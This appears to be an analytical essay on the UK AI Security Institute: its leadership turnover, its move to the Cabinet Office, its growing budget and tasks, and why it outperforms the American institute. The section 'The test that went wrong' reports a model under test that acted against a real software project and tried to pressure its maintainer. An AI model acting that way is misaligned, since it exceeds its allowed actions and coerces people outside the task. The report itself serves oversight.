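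The UK institute has changed leaders almost as often as the American one. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left for a more senior post in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A senior strategist also left, to run a charity from October.

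But the British successors already knew the institute. De Zoete had led the work of setting it up in 2023, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been head of safety at the original taskforce and later led the research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Leung remains as vice-chair. Ilott's new job included responsibility for the institute he had just left, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. The institute therefore kept much of its organisational memory, while Fall and Raman had to learn about their institutes after taking charge.

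### A new parent department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet of 22 July, announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reported the government's view that AI was changing so much that policy on it had to come from the centre. The institute's website still named DSIT in the autumn.

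In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues against the break-up. In her view, the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up in 2023 when Burnham broke it up. Such changes require new computer systems and salary adjustments, and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in total. They also take up staff time and create uncertainty for staff. Repeated restructuring risks replacing an arrangement before its gains have made up for its early losses. In *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, Government Technology quotes two industry groups that gave a similar warning and said the institute's work would be among the work that slowed down. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking ministers who was responsible for what, according to Times Higher Education's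 *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

Most of these objections apply more to the department than to the institute. DSIT's staff went to three places, but the institute moved as a whole, and its minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved with it. A tester with a question about a strange result could therefore ask the same colleague in September as in June.

The institute also continued to publish. By October it had compared open AI models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that leading companies sell. It found that recent open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The continued publishing is reassuring but not conclusive, because studies published soon after a move rely on work that began before it. If the move did damage the research, the effect might not show until 2027.

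### The test that went wrong

A safety institute's own tests can also create dangers. In July 2026 the British institute was testing an Anthropic model that had internet access, with its safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model acted against a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted.

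Afterwards the institute studied the incident. In Hollnagel's terms, it tried to learn from the failure as well as respond to it. A further question is who must now approve a test with live internet access, and whether that person can refuse.

The move to the Cabinet Office is an unlikely cause, because the government announced it on 22 July, leaving little or no time for it to affect how testers set up a test that month. Rapid growth is a more plausible contributor, since new staff may not know which connections their colleagues normally check. This is a guess.

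### More money and more tasks

The British institute has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. If its staff quadrupled, at least three-quarters of them joined in that time.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This would add about 60% to the existing budget of £66 million a year if spread over three years, or about 90% if spread over two. Either increase would probably bring in many new staff again.

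The plans that Burnham announced on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also give the institute more to do. It will publish details of new international standards, evaluate companies' models and lend its expertise to other countries. Its budget is growing too, unlike those of the organisations in Kuo's theory of military reform, which warned about getting more tasks and less money. The danger here is that experienced testers will have to train recruits, write standards and advise foreign governments in the hours they used to spend on testing.

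The institute has access to the top of government. On 29 November its leaders warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day he read parts of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) aloud to MPs, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also had the letter published and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

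This shows that an institute can move closer to its head of government and still speak publicly. But the warning was an easy test of independence because it helped Burnham, who wanted to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. A finding that embarrassed a minister, or a company whose help the government wanted, would be a harder test. The institute judges models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised up to £200 million in model credits for a new British biosecurity laboratory.

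### Whether the British role still fits

In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The institute can't require a developer to submit a model or to fix one. A year earlier, when asked about binding powers, a government minister had said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By August 2026 the government had softened its position, and Narayan said it would consider making tests before release compulsory if necessary (ITPro, *Reports*).

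Compulsory access would help in cases like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reportedly withheld from the institute. But developers might tell the institute less if it could also punish them. The institute says companies currently give it a privileged view of how they develop models, and an engineer may talk more freely about a half-understood problem to a researcher than to an inspector. Parliament could avoid this problem by requiring developers to give the institute access and leaving enforcement to another body.

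Burnham has also suggested that independent experts might work inside the developers. Like embedded safety staff, they would hear about dangers early, but the developer wouldn't control their careers. They might still come to share the developer's views after a year in its offices, so it would be sensible to rotate them regularly, even though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

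### What restructuring explains

The British institute has produced more visible results in 2026 than the American one. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The British institute also publishes more freely and has more influence on its government.

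The amount of restructuring can't explain the difference between the British and American institutes. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and both changed directors in 2026. The British one also changed its parent department, which the American one has never done.

Money best explains the difference in the vulnerabilities the two institutes have reported. A loan raises the American institute's $10 million budget to about $15 million this year. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff, so British testers can try many more ways of breaking a model. The comparison covers only a few reports and may exaggerate the gap in reported vulnerabilities, since American officials might keep some of their findings secret.

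By the same figures, the British institute has up to twice as much money per person. Higher pay could be part of its advantage, since both governments compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. But the money also covers other costs, such as research grants, so these totals can't show how much difference pay makes.

Access to models explains less of the difference between the British and American institutes. Narayan said that only Britain and the United States had early access to frontier models, and in both countries that access depends on the developers' goodwill. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agreements have ended.

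Restructuring has most affected what the American institute publishes. If the reports are right, officials took away the institute's authority to release certain findings. In the terms used earlier, this is a content effect rather than a process effect. It doesn't come from disrupted routines, so it won't fade as staff adjust. The order would have blocked the same findings even if Burns had stayed as director.

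The British institute has more influence than the American one mainly for political reasons. Burnham praised Rishi Sunak, a prime minister from the rival party, for creating the institute, whereas the Trump administration recast a body it had inherited from its opponents. The choice of leaders also contributed. For about a year Leung was both the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so someone who understood how the testers had reached a finding could take it to the prime minister. The American institute has had nobody in a similar position.

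All of this evidence comes from what the two institutes disclose. Their agreement to test models together offers a way to learn more. Before pooling their results on the next model, each institute could test it alone for a week, then publish how many serious faults it found and how many people it used. Repeating this after the American institute gets a permanent director, with the budget unchanged, would give some idea of how much the vacancy had weakened its testing.
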